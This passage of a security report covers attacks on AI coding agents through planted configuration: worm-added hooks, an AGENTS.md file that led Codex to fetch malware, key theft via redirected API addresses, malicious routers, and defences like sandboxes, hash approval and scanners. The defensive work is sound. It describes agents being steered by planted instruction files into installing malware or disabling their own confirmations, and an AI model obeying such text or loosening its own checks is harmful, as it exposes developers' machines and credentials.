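
Only the Cursor rule depends on a model following an instruction. The other four use automatic features of the tools, and two of the four work even against developers who have no AI agent.

The program then collected secrets for cloud services, npm and GitHub, and uploaded them to public repositories the attacker had created. SafeDep, which checks open-source packages for malware, identified the program as the known Miasma stealer and did not repeat the full analysis for this wave.

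The attack on one maintainer shows how quickly a stolen token could lead to new infections. At 22:38:26 UTC, the attacker created a repository for stolen data. Twenty-five seconds later, the malicious commit reached the maintainer's most popular project, and within another 49 seconds it was in four more of the maintainer's repositories. SafeDep concludes that a script was using a stolen access token. GitHub's code search found 123 repositories, across dozens of accounts, with the hooks for both Claude Code and Gemini CLI. The real number is probably higher, because the search covers only part of what GitHub hosts.

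Configuration thus helped Miasma spread by giving each stolen GitHub token a second use. To spread through packages, a worm needs a token that can publish one and a victim who installs it. With planted configuration, Miasma could spread through any repository the token could write to, and the next victim only had to open it. The evidence does not show how many developers the worm infected this way. SafeDep could not confirm how the attacker first got in. Installing a package and opening a repository both led to the same stealer, so a later theft could have started with either.

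SafeDep writes that opening an affected folder ran the program with no further interaction. That seems too strong for Claude Code, at least for someone who had just copied the project, because Claude Code shows its trust prompt before running the hook. A contributor who had already trusted the folder and then downloaded the latest changes would not have seen the prompt.

Microsoft was the best-known victim. The attacker used a contributor's stolen token to add a similar commit, backdated to March 2020, to the company's Durable Task project. Pires, Zi and colleagues, in *Miasma worm targets Microsoft, compromises 73 GitHub repositories*, found hooks for Claude and Gemini and a VS Code task in that commit. The 73 in their title counts the Microsoft repositories that went offline on 5 June, but HaystackID, a legal-data company, points out that the public record doesn't establish whether all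 of them carried the program.

Microsoft told The Hacker News (2026) that it had temporarily removed some repositories while it investigated possible malicious content. It restored them after a review, according to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft's GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026). The security company StepSecurity reported that an attacker had used the same contributor's account in May to compromise the project's Python package.

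Other attackers can copy the technique. Purported source code for Miasma appeared on 9 June, and Dataminr, which sells alerts about emerging threats, counted 15 AI coding tools among Miasma's targets. Microsoft has analysed another worm, used in a campaign called Chaindrop, that can use stolen GitHub credentials to add Claude and VS Code configuration to repositories.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

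A hostile file can also sit outside a project. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an alert from a customer's machine, where a coding agent had tried to install a known malicious npm package. Forever Security, which sells software that monitors agents, blocked the installation. When its researchers looked for the source of the request, they found an AGENTS.md file, written to look like ordinary engineering notes, in the customer's Downloads folder.

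Nobody at the customer knew how the file got there. The researchers attribute it to a website download. Web pages can start a download without a click and choose the file's name and contents. Operating systems stop a downloaded program from running until the user approves it, but this protection doesn't apply to an instruction file because it is plain text. If someone later starts an agent in the Downloads folder, the agent finds the file and treats it as guidance from the user.

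To test this, the researchers built a web page that saved such a file when the visitor clicked away. They ran the original AGENTS.md in Codex on an isolated virtual machine, and Codex followed it as far as fetching and running the malicious package. According to Forever Security, the file tells the agent to rewrite its own configuration, after which the attacker can install malware or steal the agent's login token. The researchers also reproduced the attack on Claude Code.

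The file and the blocked installation are therefore well documented, but web delivery has only been shown to be possible, not confirmed for this customer. Forever Security also reports that about half of its customers run an agent in a Downloads folder. Those customers are organisations, and a single employee could be enough for one to be counted, so the figure is weak evidence of how often people work this way.

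### The dispute over trust prompts

Forever Security doesn't expect OpenAI or Anthropic to fix this. It argues that an agent following the instruction file in its folder is working as designed, like a browser displaying a phishing page. Other researchers disagree with vendors about how far this reasoning extends.

Anthropic declined Adversa AI's report because, in its view, a user who trusts a folder consents to all of its configuration, including starting the configured servers. CVE-2025-59536, by contrast, was a flaw because the servers started before the user answered the trust prompt.

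Anthropic applied the same rule to *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026), by the security training company Immersive Labs. In the scenario it describes, a maintainer trusts their own project and months later switches to a stranger's branch to review a pull request. When the maintainer opens Claude Code, it starts an MCP server that the stranger declared, even if the maintainer is not signed in. Anthropic replied that trust in a folder extends to content the user checks out later, including other branches, and that VS Code's trust prompt works the same way.

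There is a good case for this position. A coding agent builds and tests projects, which means running code that other people wrote, and a hostile project can exploit that in many ways without touching the agent's configuration. At some point the user has to decide whether to trust the source. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code's typical users are developers who already install packages from untrusted sources several times a week. More prompts may not help. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and it believes they pay less attention to each one as the number grows. The same people answer the trust prompt, although the 93% figure covers only requests made during a session.

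Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may decide where to draw the boundary, but objects that users cannot meaningfully consent to programs the prompt doesn't mention. A reasonable person might think "trust this folder" means trusting the code inside it, without expecting a program to start immediately with access to everything else on the machine. Claude Code's earlier prompt and Gemini CLI's current one show that an agent's prompt can include this information.

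Adversa AI also points to an inconsistency in the version of Claude Code it tested. When a project requested the mode that bypasses permission prompts, Claude Code showed a separate red warning with "No, exit" preselected. It showed no such warning when a project approved its own MCP servers, although those servers start without any decision by the model. Anthropic answered that the two settings concern different parts of the product, and that extra protection for one doesn't mean the other is missing a boundary.

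Immersive Labs also argues that trusting a repository today is different from trusting every branch that anyone may later propose for it. It suggests that when a user grants trust, the agent should record a fingerprint of each configuration file that can run code, and that if one of those files changes, the agent should name it and ask for trust again. Immersive Labs concedes that some users would click through the new prompt and that an attacker on the machine could alter the records.

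The researchers have the better argument about what users should be told before they consent and how long that consent should last. Cursor already asks again when an MCP declaration changes, so repeating the prompt is practical. Without that prompt, the maintainer in Immersive Labs' example has no warning. A prompt that appears only when an executable setting changes would also be much rarer than the permission prompts users have learned to approve. But Anthropic is right that better wording cannot make a hostile project safe, and the applicant with the coding challenge would probably have accepted a detailed prompt too.

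Vendors sometimes improve an approval prompt even when they reject the report behind it. Adversa AI's *SymJack* describes an attack on five coding agents in which the approval prompt showed one file while the agent wrote to another. Google, Cursor and Anthropic all rejected the report, but Anthropic changed Claude Code to show the file's real location.

Adversa AI also proposes that agents ignore any project setting that approves the project's own servers or tools, and accept such settings only from the user or an administrator. Anthropic already treats several other settings this way. The protection wouldn't depend on the user's attention, but it would be less convenient for teams because each member would have to opt in once. For automated builds, where nobody can answer a question, Adversa AI advises against running Claude Code on untrusted pull requests at all.

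## Redirecting an agent's traffic to capture its key

An attacker can steal an agent's key with a settings file that sends the agent's requests to the attacker's server. The agent attaches its key to every request, so the attacker does not need to run a program or mislead the model.

### One request before and after the change

Suppose Wren's developer has an API key from the model's provider and asks Wren to fix the failing test. Wren builds a request from the developer's words, the relevant code, the instruction file and a list of tools the model may call. It reads the provider's address from its configuration and opens an encrypted connection. The server presents a certificate, a signed document showing that it controls the name in the address. Wren checks the certificate and sends the request, with the key in a header (a labelled line before the content). The provider decrypts the request,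 checks the key, charges the account and returns the model's reply.

Now suppose the settings in the invoicing library replace the provider's address with an attacker's. Wren assembles the same request and attaches the same key. The attacker's server presents a valid certificate for the attacker's domain, which matches the configured address, so the check succeeds. The server decrypts the request and records the key. It can then forward the request to the provider and return the reply, so the developer sees the test repaired as usual.

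Encryption in transit and certificate checks don't protect the key when the configured address belongs to an attacker. Encryption stops others from reading the traffic between Wren and the server, and the certificate proves that the server owns its address, but Wren still sends the key to the attacker. Storing the key in the operating system's keychain doesn't help either, because Wren retrieves the key to send it. To prevent this theft, the agent would have to tie each secret to one destination and refuse to send it anywhere else.

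Claude Code reads its server address from an environment variable, ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, which a settings file can define. Changing this address also exposes people who sign in with a subscription instead of an API key. According to Anthropic, if only the address changes, Claude Code still uses the saved login to authenticate requests to the new server.

### Keys sent before the trust prompt

Donenfeld and Vanunu found their third Claude Code flaw while trying to observe the program's traffic. They set the address variable to an interception proxy on their own machine and started Claude Code. Before they answered the trust prompt, the program sent several requests. The requests included file names from the repository and recent commit messages, and each one carried the full API key in a form the proxy could read.

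An attacker could therefore put the address of a hostile server in a project's settings and wait for someone to start Claude Code there. The attacker could capture the key even if the developer declined to trust the folder. Unlike CVE-2025-59536, this flaw, CVE-2026-21852, did not run the attacker's code on the developer's machine.

Check Point reported the flaw on 28 October 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on 28 December, taking longer than it had for either of the flaws the researchers reported earlier. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the flaw affects all versions before 2.0.65. Users with automatic updates already had the fix when the entry was published on 21 January 2026, while everyone else had to update manually. Updating does not disable a key that has already leaked.

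A thief with the key could run up charges on the victim's account or interrupt the victim's work by using up the account's credit. Donenfeld and Vanunu were more concerned about workspaces, which in Anthropic's API are shared areas for a team's keys and files (not the project folders on a developer's machine). Any key for a workspace gives access to its files, including those colleagues uploaded with other keys. The API does not let users download uploaded files, but the researchers got around this by having Claude make an identical copy that they could download. A thief could also delete files, plant altered ones or fill the 100 GB storage limit.

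The NVD entry lists GitHub's severity score for the flaw, which is 5.3 out of 10. GitLab's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) gives 6.3 under an older version of the same scoring system. Both scores are based on a low impact on confidentiality. That seems fair for a developer working alone with a spending limit, but too low for a team that keeps sensitive files in a shared workspace.

Claude Code now sends no API requests until the user accepts the trust prompt. This fix changes only when requests are sent, so a developer who trusts a hostile project may still send it the key. Codex avoids this by ignoring project settings that would redirect credentials.

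### The OpenClaw one-click flaw

OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot, had a similar flaw in early 2026, but the hostile address came from a link. OpenClaw's gateway is the program that accepts commands for the agent. Users control the gateway through a web page, which stores a token for it after they sign in.

The project's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), explains that the page took a new gateway address from the link that opened it, did not check the address, and automatically connected to it and sent the stored token. Clicking a crafted link or visiting a malicious site could therefore send a user's token to an attacker's server. The security company depthfirst, which reported the flaw, adds in *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) that the page saved the new address as a setting,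 so the link exposed the token by changing the configuration.

Many users had set up their gateway to accept connections only from their own computer. According to the advisory, this did not protect them, because the victim's browser makes the outgoing connection and can act as a bridge back to the gateway. The token also gave the attacker administrator rights. depthfirst showed that its holder could change OpenClaw's safety settings to turn off the user's confirmations and move commands out of their isolated container, and could then run anything on the host.

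| | Claude Code (CVE-2026-21852) | OpenClaw (CVE-2026-25253) |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Source of the hostile address | Settings file in a project | Link or malicious website |
| Secret sent | API key or other data | Gateway token |
| What the secret gives access to | The account's credit and shared files | The agent and the computer it runs on |
| Affected versions | Before 2.0.65 | Up to 2026.1.28 |
| Severity (CVSS 3.1) | 6.3 | 8.8 |
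| Repair | No API requests before the user accepts the trust prompt | User must confirm a new gateway address |

OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29. depthfirst lists 2026.1.24-1 as the last vulnerable version, but the advisory gives a wider range, which is safer to follow. depthfirst advises users to rotate any token that may have leaked.

The same mistake appeared elsewhere in OpenClaw. GitLab's *GHSA-3cw3-5vxw-g2h3* (2026), dated 31 March, describes a remote setup process that saved a gateway address it had discovered without asking the user, which exposed the gateway's credentials. In GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026), from July, the model could choose the address that received the credentials. That flaw was narrower because the address had to be on the same machine, so an attacker would have needed a program listening there. The confirmation added in January covered only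 one way of setting the address, and other parts of the program could still send a stored secret to an address from an untrusted source.

### Reading the code and changing the replies

Each request to the model gives a hostile endpoint the key and whatever the agent has read for the task, which may include source code, customer data and other secrets. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains why even honest intermediaries, which it calls API routers, have this access. A router ends the client's encrypted session and opens a separate one to the provider, so it can read the whole exchange, including prompts, replies and the inputs and outputs of every tool.

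The router can also alter the model's replies, and the agent cannot tell an altered reply from the provider's own. Suppose the model tells Wren to run the test suite, and the router substitutes a different command. Wren handles that command like any other request from the model. Unlike with prompt injection, a model trained to resist planted instructions has no chance to refuse, because the attacker writes the reply directly. The remaining obstacles are Wren's approval settings and any sandbox, though the attacker also controls the explanation the developer reads before approving the command.

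*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues of 428 routers, of which nine (about 2%) inserted malicious tool calls and 18 (about 4%) misused credentials passing through them. Two used adaptive methods to evade detection. These rates describe routers on the open market, so they are a poor guide to the risk from a company's own proxy or from an endpoint planted by an attacker, which would be malicious by design. The attacks work best against agents set to act with the fewest confirmations.

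### The two proxy settings files

The two settings files that Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found on VirusTotal would put a third party in this position. The configuration sets a proxy's address and an API key, and turns off telemetry, error reporting and cost warnings.

Google infers from this that someone wanted the agent to appear normal while it sent its traffic to an unknown service. Its researchers looked into one of the proxies and found similar domains on the same infrastructure, with names drawn from cryptocurrency, finance and technology. Customers could contact the operator only through Discord or Telegram. No security product had formally flagged the operator's public sites as malicious.

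These are reasons to avoid the service, but none of them shows that it stole anything. Google also warns that a rogue endpoint could send malicious instructions or vulnerable code back to the agent, but does not report seeing either proxy do this.

The settings have ordinary uses. Anthropic documents the telemetry and error-report switches as privacy options. Claude Code calculates costs from list prices unless an organisation supplies its own rates, so a discount reseller's customers would see misleading figures and might well turn the warnings off.

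The embedded key is evidence against the theft of developers' own credentials. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code doesn't use a developer's subscription when the developer connects with a gateway's credential. If the proxy's operator issued the embedded key, the proxy only receives a key the operator already has. A file meant to capture the developer's login would work better if it contained the proxy's address but no key. The proxy still receives any other secrets the agent reads.

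### Custom endpoints in ordinary use

Many organisations deliberately route their agents' requests to a model provider through a proxy they run, called an LLM gateway (unrelated to OpenClaw's gateway). The gateway issues each developer a credential. When a request arrives, it checks the credential, applies the organisation's access and budget rules, and forwards the request with a provider key stored only on the server. Anthropic lists further benefits, including usage tracking, a log of every model request and the ability to change provider without changing anything on developers' machines.

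Claude Code reaches such a gateway through the same address variable exploited in CVE-2026-21852, so banning custom endpoints would also disable this safeguard. The gateway limits the damage from a redirect because a hostile server would receive one developer's gateway credential, which the organisation can cancel without replacing the provider key. However, the gateway itself becomes a more valuable target. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* notes that in March 2026, malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular program for building gateways, collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets.

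Organisations can allow one custom endpoint and refuse all others. According to Anthropic, an address in the administrator's settings overrides even one that a developer sets in the shell. From version 2.1.285, an administrator can also have Claude Code refuse any session that uses a different address, even one that connects directly to Anthropic. Organisations that use a gateway need to put these settings in a file on each machine, because sessions that go through a gateway don't receive settings from Anthropic's servers. Developers can check the address in use on Claude Code's status screen.

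Locking the address does not stop an attacker from changing the route traffic takes to it. Anthropic notes that the list of permitted services does not cover proxy and certificate settings. If an attacker changed both, Claude Code could connect through the attacker's proxy and accept a false certificate for the correct address. Anthropic therefore advises administrators to set these values centrally as well.

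## Protecting configuration from unauthorised change

Some defences stop an agent from changing its own settings, and others stop it from loading settings that nobody has approved. Monitoring is meant to detect changes that get past both. An organisation needs more than one of these because planted text, downloaded projects and malware reach configuration files by different routes.

### Settings the agent cannot write

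Planted text does much less harm if the agent can't edit the files that set its own limits. Telling the agent to leave those files alone is not enough. Anthropic explains that the Claude Code program enforces permission rules, while an instruction file only influences what the model tries to do.

*Codex CLI Permission Profiles* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex keeps its configuration folders read-only, even when it is allowed to write to the rest of the workspace. Claude Code has a list of protected paths, which includes its own settings, MCP declarations, editor settings and shell startup files. The permission mode determines how Claude Code handles an attempt to edit one of them.

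According to Anthropic, Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code now normally start in auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Ordinary edits inside the project skip this review. Edits to protected paths go to the classifier even if a rule in the settings allows them, so a project can't approve changes to the agent's settings in advance. This addresses attacks like CVE-2025-53773, in which planted text led Copilot to turn off its own confirmations. In the mode that bypasses permissions, Claude Code edits protected paths without review.

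An organisation that doesn't want a model to make this decision can block writes outside the working folders. With that setting on, Claude Code's editing tools also can't change settings files in any mode. But a rule for the editing tools doesn't cover shell commands, which can also write to files.

### Operating-system sandboxes

A sandbox enforced by the operating system restricts a command while it runs, regardless of why the model issued it. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex uses one by default on the user's machine, typically limiting commands to the workspace and giving them no network access.

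Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When enabled, it stops shell commands from writing to the agent's settings, skills, hooks and MCP declarations, even in folders where the user has allowed writing. Anthropic explains that a command that could edit those files could add a hook or an MCP server, which Claude Code would then run outside the sandbox.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Hooks and local MCP servers run outside it with the user's full access, so it doesn't contain a hostile hook that arrived with a project. The sandbox isn't available on native Windows. On other systems, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if it can't start, and may retry a failed command outside it. If an existing rule allows the command, the rule also approves the retry. Otherwise, the classifier decides in auto mode and the user decides in manual mode. Users and administrators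 can turn off both fallbacks.

A developer can also contain hooks and MCP servers by running all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's standalone sandbox. According to Anthropic, however, the standalone sandbox has to leave Claude Code's own configuration paths writable. A hostile hook inside it may be unable to reach the rest of the machine but still able to change the agent's settings for the next session. Isolating all of Claude Code therefore works best when each task starts with a clean copy of the configuration.

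### Administrator settings

Administrator settings protect against projects or users loosening the rules. Claude Code reads these settings from a system folder, a device-management profile or Anthropic's servers. An administrator can require the sandbox, have Claude Code refuse to start without it, and forbid retrying commands outside it. With these restrictions in place, Claude Code from version 2.1.285 also ignores project settings that would loosen the sandbox, but developers can still exempt commands from the sandbox in their own user settings.

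An administrator can stop developers and projects from adding to the organisation's list of permitted actions, but this restriction also makes Claude Code ignore useful prohibitions they have set. This can leave the policy weaker than the administrator intended, so Anthropic advises moving those prohibitions into the central policy.

An organisation can also override its own policy by accident. By default, Claude Code takes most settings from the highest-ranked administrator source and ignores the others. Suppose Wren's developer worked for a company that used Claude Code and had a strict policy file on every laptop. If someone later delivered a short policy from Anthropic's servers, most of the strict file would stop applying. Claude Code's status screen shows which source is in use and which was skipped, so an administrator can check one machine before a wider rollout.

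Errors in a policy usually make Claude Code stricter. It refuses to start if the policy file isn't valid JSON. If a setting has only one restrictive value and Claude Code can't interpret the value it was given, it applies the restrictive one. However, if the operating system denies access to the policy file and there is no other administrator source, sessions start without the policy.

A developer with administrator rights on the laptop can edit the policy, although device-management software can restore it on a schedule. The policy covers only Claude Code, so a developer who opens the same project in another agent needs equivalent rules there, such as Codex's administrator requirements.

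### Trust checks before loading

Agents differ in how much a user approves by trusting a folder. Codex loads a project's hooks only if the user trusts the project. Even then, OpenAI says, Codex skips each new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it.

Codex doesn't require the second review for MCP servers that it requires for hooks. When Datadog Security Labs, the research group of a monitoring company, tested a project that declared a local MCP server, Codex started the server after the user trusted the project and before the user typed a first prompt. An attacker who can use either would therefore choose an MCP server.

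Gemini CLI also checks hooks individually. According to Google's *Gemini CLI hooks*, if a project hook's name or command changes, for example when the developer downloads a colleague's latest work, the agent treats the hook as new and untrusted and warns the user before running it.

In automated builds, Gemini CLI used to trust the workspace automatically, even when the build reviewed a stranger's pull request. Google has since changed this, according to an advisory reproduced by Miggo, a security company.

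| Agent | Protection | On by default |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code | Review of the agent's edits to its own settings | Yes, by a model |
| Claude Code | Sandbox for shell commands | No |
| Codex | Sandbox for local commands, with no network access | Yes |
| Codex | Read-only configuration folders in the workspace | Yes |
| Codex | Review of each new or changed hook | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | Warning about new or changed project hooks | Yes |

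### Approving a file by its hash

An agent can detect changes to a file since the user approved it by storing the file's cryptographic hash, a short value calculated from its contents. Changing a single character produces a different hash, and modern hash functions make it impractical to construct a second file with the same hash. Codex uses this method to record trust in hooks.

Suppose Wren does the same for MCP declarations. The developer opens the project, and Wren displays the declaration for the database server, including the command that starts it. After the developer approves it, Wren saves the file's hash in the developer's profile, where neither the project nor the agent's tools can write.

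Each time Wren starts, it reads the declaration, recalculates the hash and compares it with the saved value. On Wednesday, a colleague adds an option to the command. The hash now begins 02b9, so Wren doesn't start the server. It shows the developer what changed and asks for approval again. An attacker who replaced the command after the first approval, as in Cursor's CVE-2025-54136, would trigger the same request.

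Wren has to start the server from the same copy of the text that it hashed, or an attacker could change the file between the check and the launch. Malware running under the developer's account could also replace the saved hash, so this method protects mainly against projects and planted text.

The hash covers only the declaration, not the program it starts. If the command runs a script in the project, someone can rewrite the script without changing the hash. Datadog Security Labs found the same limit in Codex's hook review, where the user approves the hook's definition but not the contents of the files it refers to. Wren could fix this by including the script in the hash, but that doesn't work for a program that Wren downloads at startup.

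### Why versions and dependencies matter

Many MCP declarations name a package, which a package runner downloads and starts. If the declaration gives no version, the runner generally uses the newest one. In the example, the developer approves the colleague's change on Wednesday, and the package's publisher releases a new version over the weekend.

| Day | Declaration | Hash begins | Wren asks | Package version that starts |
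| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Monday | First seen | 7c1e | Yes | 1.4.0 |
| Wednesday | Colleague adds an option | 02b9 | Yes | 1.4.0 |
| Next Monday | Unchanged | 02b9 | No | 1.5.0 |

On the second Monday, the developer's approval is still valid but the code has changed. If an attacker has stolen the publisher's token, as Miasma did with npm packages, version 1.5.0 could be malicious. The change might reach some colleagues later than others, because a package runner can reuse a copy it downloaded earlier.

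Version pinning means naming an exact version in the declaration. If version 1.4.0 is pinned, the runner does not use 1.5.0 until somebody edits the file. That edit changes the hash, which triggers the approval prompt again.

Pinning a package's version does not pin the versions of its dependencies. Version 1.4.0 of the database server might accept any recent version of a logging library, so a fresh installation next week could include a newer library, which would run with the same access as the server. To prevent this, the team needs a lockfile, which records the exact version of every installed package, and an installation method that follows it. For a server that comes as a container image, the team can specify the image's digest, a hash that identifies its exact contents, including the libraries.

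Pinning also delays security fixes, because the old version stays in use until someone updates it. A team that pins its servers therefore has to review updates regularly.

### Unpinned packages and broad permissions in public projects

Unpinned servers are common in public projects. *Scanning the Harness* (2026), by Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues at Red Hat and Ben-Gurion University, examined 3,171 GitHub repositories containing agent configuration for three kinds of security exposure. Of these repositories, 511 were collections of skills and 2,660 were assembled setups, which combine at least two kinds of component, such as skills and MCP declarations.

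| Exposure | Setups | Share of all 2,660 | Share of setups with the relevant component |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| MCP package without a fixed version | 260 | 9.8% | 24.5% |
| Settings that allow a broad range of commands | 67 | 2.5% | 12.6% |
| Skills that pre-approve a broad range of commands | 101 | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| Any of these | 409 | 15.4% | – |

For organisations that use MCP, 24.5% is the more useful figure, because a setup without MCP servers can't have an unpinned one. Neither percentage describes GitHub as a whole. The researchers found repositories through topic labels, curated lists and plugin marketplaces, which favour projects that advertise their agent tools. They also left out projects that had only instruction files.

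While reviewing their results, Kapner and colleagues found an error in their scanner. It had treated permission to run the file-search program find with any options as permission to run anything, because find has an option that starts other programs. According to Claude Code's documentation, however, a broad rule for find does not approve that option. The researchers had checked the scanner with a separate program, but they had built the same assumption into it, so it gave the same wrong answer.

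The correction removed 62 findings and lowered the share of setups with any of the six issues the study counted, which include formatting faults, from 18.9% to 18.3%. The change is small, but it shows that a scanner must account for how a specific version of an agent interprets each rule.

A declaration in a repository also doesn't prove that anyone is exposed when the agent runs. A user is exposed only if their agent loads the file and interprets it as expected, and no other control intervenes. For example, the user may never have trusted the folder, or a sandbox or administrator rule may limit the command. The study counted declarations and checked their meaning against documentation, but did not observe agents in use.

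When Claude Code enters auto mode, it suspends rules that allow any shell command or any program in a language such as Python, and it restores them when the user leaves that mode. Many of the 67 broad settings would therefore probably have no effect in auto mode. The unpinned packages are more worrying because auto mode reviews the agent's actions, not the code inside a server that is already running.

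The study may also have missed exposures. It didn't examine packages' own dependencies, and its list of broad permissions left out some build tools that can run code. Nobody has measured how many problems the scanner missed.

### Code review and automated scanning

Reviewing changes before they enter a shared project protects everyone who later downloads it. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra recommend that organisations define which agent files a repository may contain and require an automated review before anyone merges them. The reviewer of an MCP declaration needs to know which program it starts, which version it uses, and what access the program has. Instruction files need the same attention, especially since Claude Code's list of protected paths doesn't include the main instruction file in a project's top folder.

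The code-hosting service has to enforce review of changes to settings files. By default, Claude Code's classifier blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, but it lets the agent push changes straight to the project's main branch. Unless the hosting service protects that branch, a changed settings file could reach colleagues without a pull request.

Scanners can do part of the work. Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *AGENT AUDIT*, describe an open-source scanner for Python agents and their configuration. It has four parts:

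- The code scanner traces untrusted input through each function to see whether it reaches a dangerous operation, such as running a command.
- The secret scanner looks for text shaped like a credential and discards likely placeholders.
- The configuration scanner reads MCP files in nine formats and checks for problems such as overly broad file access or a server from an unverified source.
- The privilege scanner looks for signs that the agent runs with more system rights than it needs.

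Agent Audit then removes duplicates and gives each finding a confidence score, which determines whether the finding blocks a build, produces a warning or stays hidden. A scan takes about a second, so a team can run one on every proposed change.

Zhang and colleagues tested the scanner on 22 samples containing 42 known flaws. It found 40 and raised six false alarms, all from its MCP rules. Two general-purpose code scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 flaws with no false alarms. Neither found any of the MCP flaws, because they don't interpret configuration files.

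The comparison supports using a scanner designed for agent configuration, but its score of 40 out of 42 is probably optimistic because the researchers built both the scanner and the test, and used few samples. They chose those samples for their flaws, so the six false alarms are weak evidence of how often the scanner would interrupt a team working on ordinary projects. The scanner also checks JavaScript and TypeScript only by matching text patterns, and does not follow data from one function to another.

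### Approval fatigue and models as reviewers

Many of these defences rely on the user to answer a prompt, and people answer repeated prompts less carefully, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. OpenAI illustrates the problem with 10,000 actions that Codex took inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 needed review. A reviewing model approved 713 and denied seven. A person doing that review would have answered about 100 requests for each one worth refusing.

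Sandboxes reduce the number of approval prompts without requiring anyone to review the requests. Tying approval to a file's hash also helps, since the user sees a prompt only when the file changes. Vendors increasingly use a model for the remaining decisions. The model is the default reviewer in Claude Code, while in Codex, according to OpenAI, the user remains the default reviewer and can hand eligible requests to a model.

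OpenAI's figures show how much work a model can take over, but not how many dangerous actions it approved. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety. The auto mode classifier has sensible instructions for configuration, such as blocking a change that points an API address at an unrelated company's server, but it has to judge whether the server is unrelated.

A model that judges files has to read them, so an attacker can also include text meant to persuade it. Claude Code reduces this risk by not sending its classifier the contents of files and web pages that the agent has read. However, the classifier does receive the project's CLAUDE.md, an instruction file that a stranger may have written.

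Google's model flagged the malicious skills that most security products had missed, including the one with a disclaimer about authorised use. That is encouraging, but Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra don't report how often the model misses malicious files or flags harmless ones.

Kapner and colleagues had a model decide cases that depended on context, such as whether a suspicious declaration was only a template. One of the researchers then reviewed the findings by hand and agreed with 93.3% of the study's labels overall, but with only 70.7% of the 157 that the model had decided. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, those 157 cases scored 0.23.

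A single researcher's judgment can also be wrong, and the disputed cases hardly affected the study's totals. But a team would most want a second opinion on those cases. It is safer to use fixed rules for whatever they can check, such as whether a package has a version number, and to have a person review the model's assessment of new hooks, servers and endpoints.

### Monitoring for changes

Claude Code can run a hook whenever it detects a change to a settings file. An organisation can use this to record the change or alert its security team. Anthropic notes that the hook doesn't run for administrator settings delivered through device management or from its own servers, so the organisation has to log changes to those settings where it makes them. An attacker who can edit the user's settings file can remove a hook stored there, so the hook belongs in the administrator settings.

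A hook that runs when Claude Code detects a configuration change may miss changes that malware makes while the program is closed. Comparing the configuration with a saved baseline can catch them later. Agent Audit has a rule for MCP configuration that differs from its baseline, and an organisation can check other settings the same way by storing their hashes on a separate system. Like approval by hash, this comparison can't detect a new version of an unpinned package, because the new version doesn't change the file.

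Logs of the agent's actions help explain how a change happened. OpenAI keeps such logs for its own use of Codex, and also uses administrator settings and network rules. If a new MCP server appears in a settings file, the log may show that the agent added it just after reading a web page. If the log has no matching action, the change may have come from another program on the machine or arrived with the project.

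## How secrets become exposed in agent configuration

Developers and agents copy secrets during ordinary work, so a secret can end up in a log, a public repository or a stranger's computer without any attack. For example, logs of an agent's actions, which help an organisation investigate changes, can also contain the agent's keys.

### A key in a settings file

Suppose the payments company handles complaints through an online ticket service, and Wren's developer wants Wren to read the tickets. The service offers an MCP server, and its setup guide shows a declaration with a placeholder for an API key. The developer creates a key on the service's website, pastes it into the declaration and saves the file.

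Any program running under the developer's account can now read the key. If a backup service copies the file to the cloud, so can anyone with access to the developer's backups. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, adds that a flaw in unrelated software may let an attacker read files, and that other users of a shared computer may be able to open the file. Trail of Bits found that on macOS, Anthropic's Claude Desktop app set its configuration file's permissions to let every user read it. Whether another user could reach the file also depends on the permissions of the folders around it.

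Developers can expose secrets by following setup guides. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that guides for popular MCP servers often put keys in command-line options or in the settings file. Examples for PostgreSQL databases include the full connection string with username and password. GitGuardian sells tools that find leaked secrets, but anyone can check its claim against the guides.

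*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reports that the original MCP specification didn't mention where to keep credentials, and that almost all the first sample servers used passwords or tokens that never expired. The official examples have since changed, but thousands of developers had already built servers on the old pattern.

Developers often have no better option than a key. The OAuth standard lets a user sign in through a browser and give a program limited access, usually through a short-lived token. MCP added support for OAuth in March 2025, but Trail of Bits points out that many of the services behind MCP servers don't support it, so their users still need a key.

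### The file enters version control

The developer commits the declaration so that colleagues get the same tool. Everyone with access to the repository, including contractors, can now read the key, and so can the machines that build the project. If the company later makes the project public, anyone can read it. The key stays readable even after someone removes it from the current file, because version control keeps the earlier versions.

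Teams seem to be less careful with private repositories. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored in 2025, compared with 5.6% of the public ones. Developers may be relying on the repositories' privacy and planning to remove the secrets later.

Agents can also expose secrets in the commits they help write. In August 2025, public commits that named Claude Code as co-author contained 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate. By December the rate had fallen to 13 per 1,000, roughly the same as for people. These figures cover all kinds of files, not just agent configuration, and a developer could still have checked each commit before publishing it.

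### The key enters a conversation

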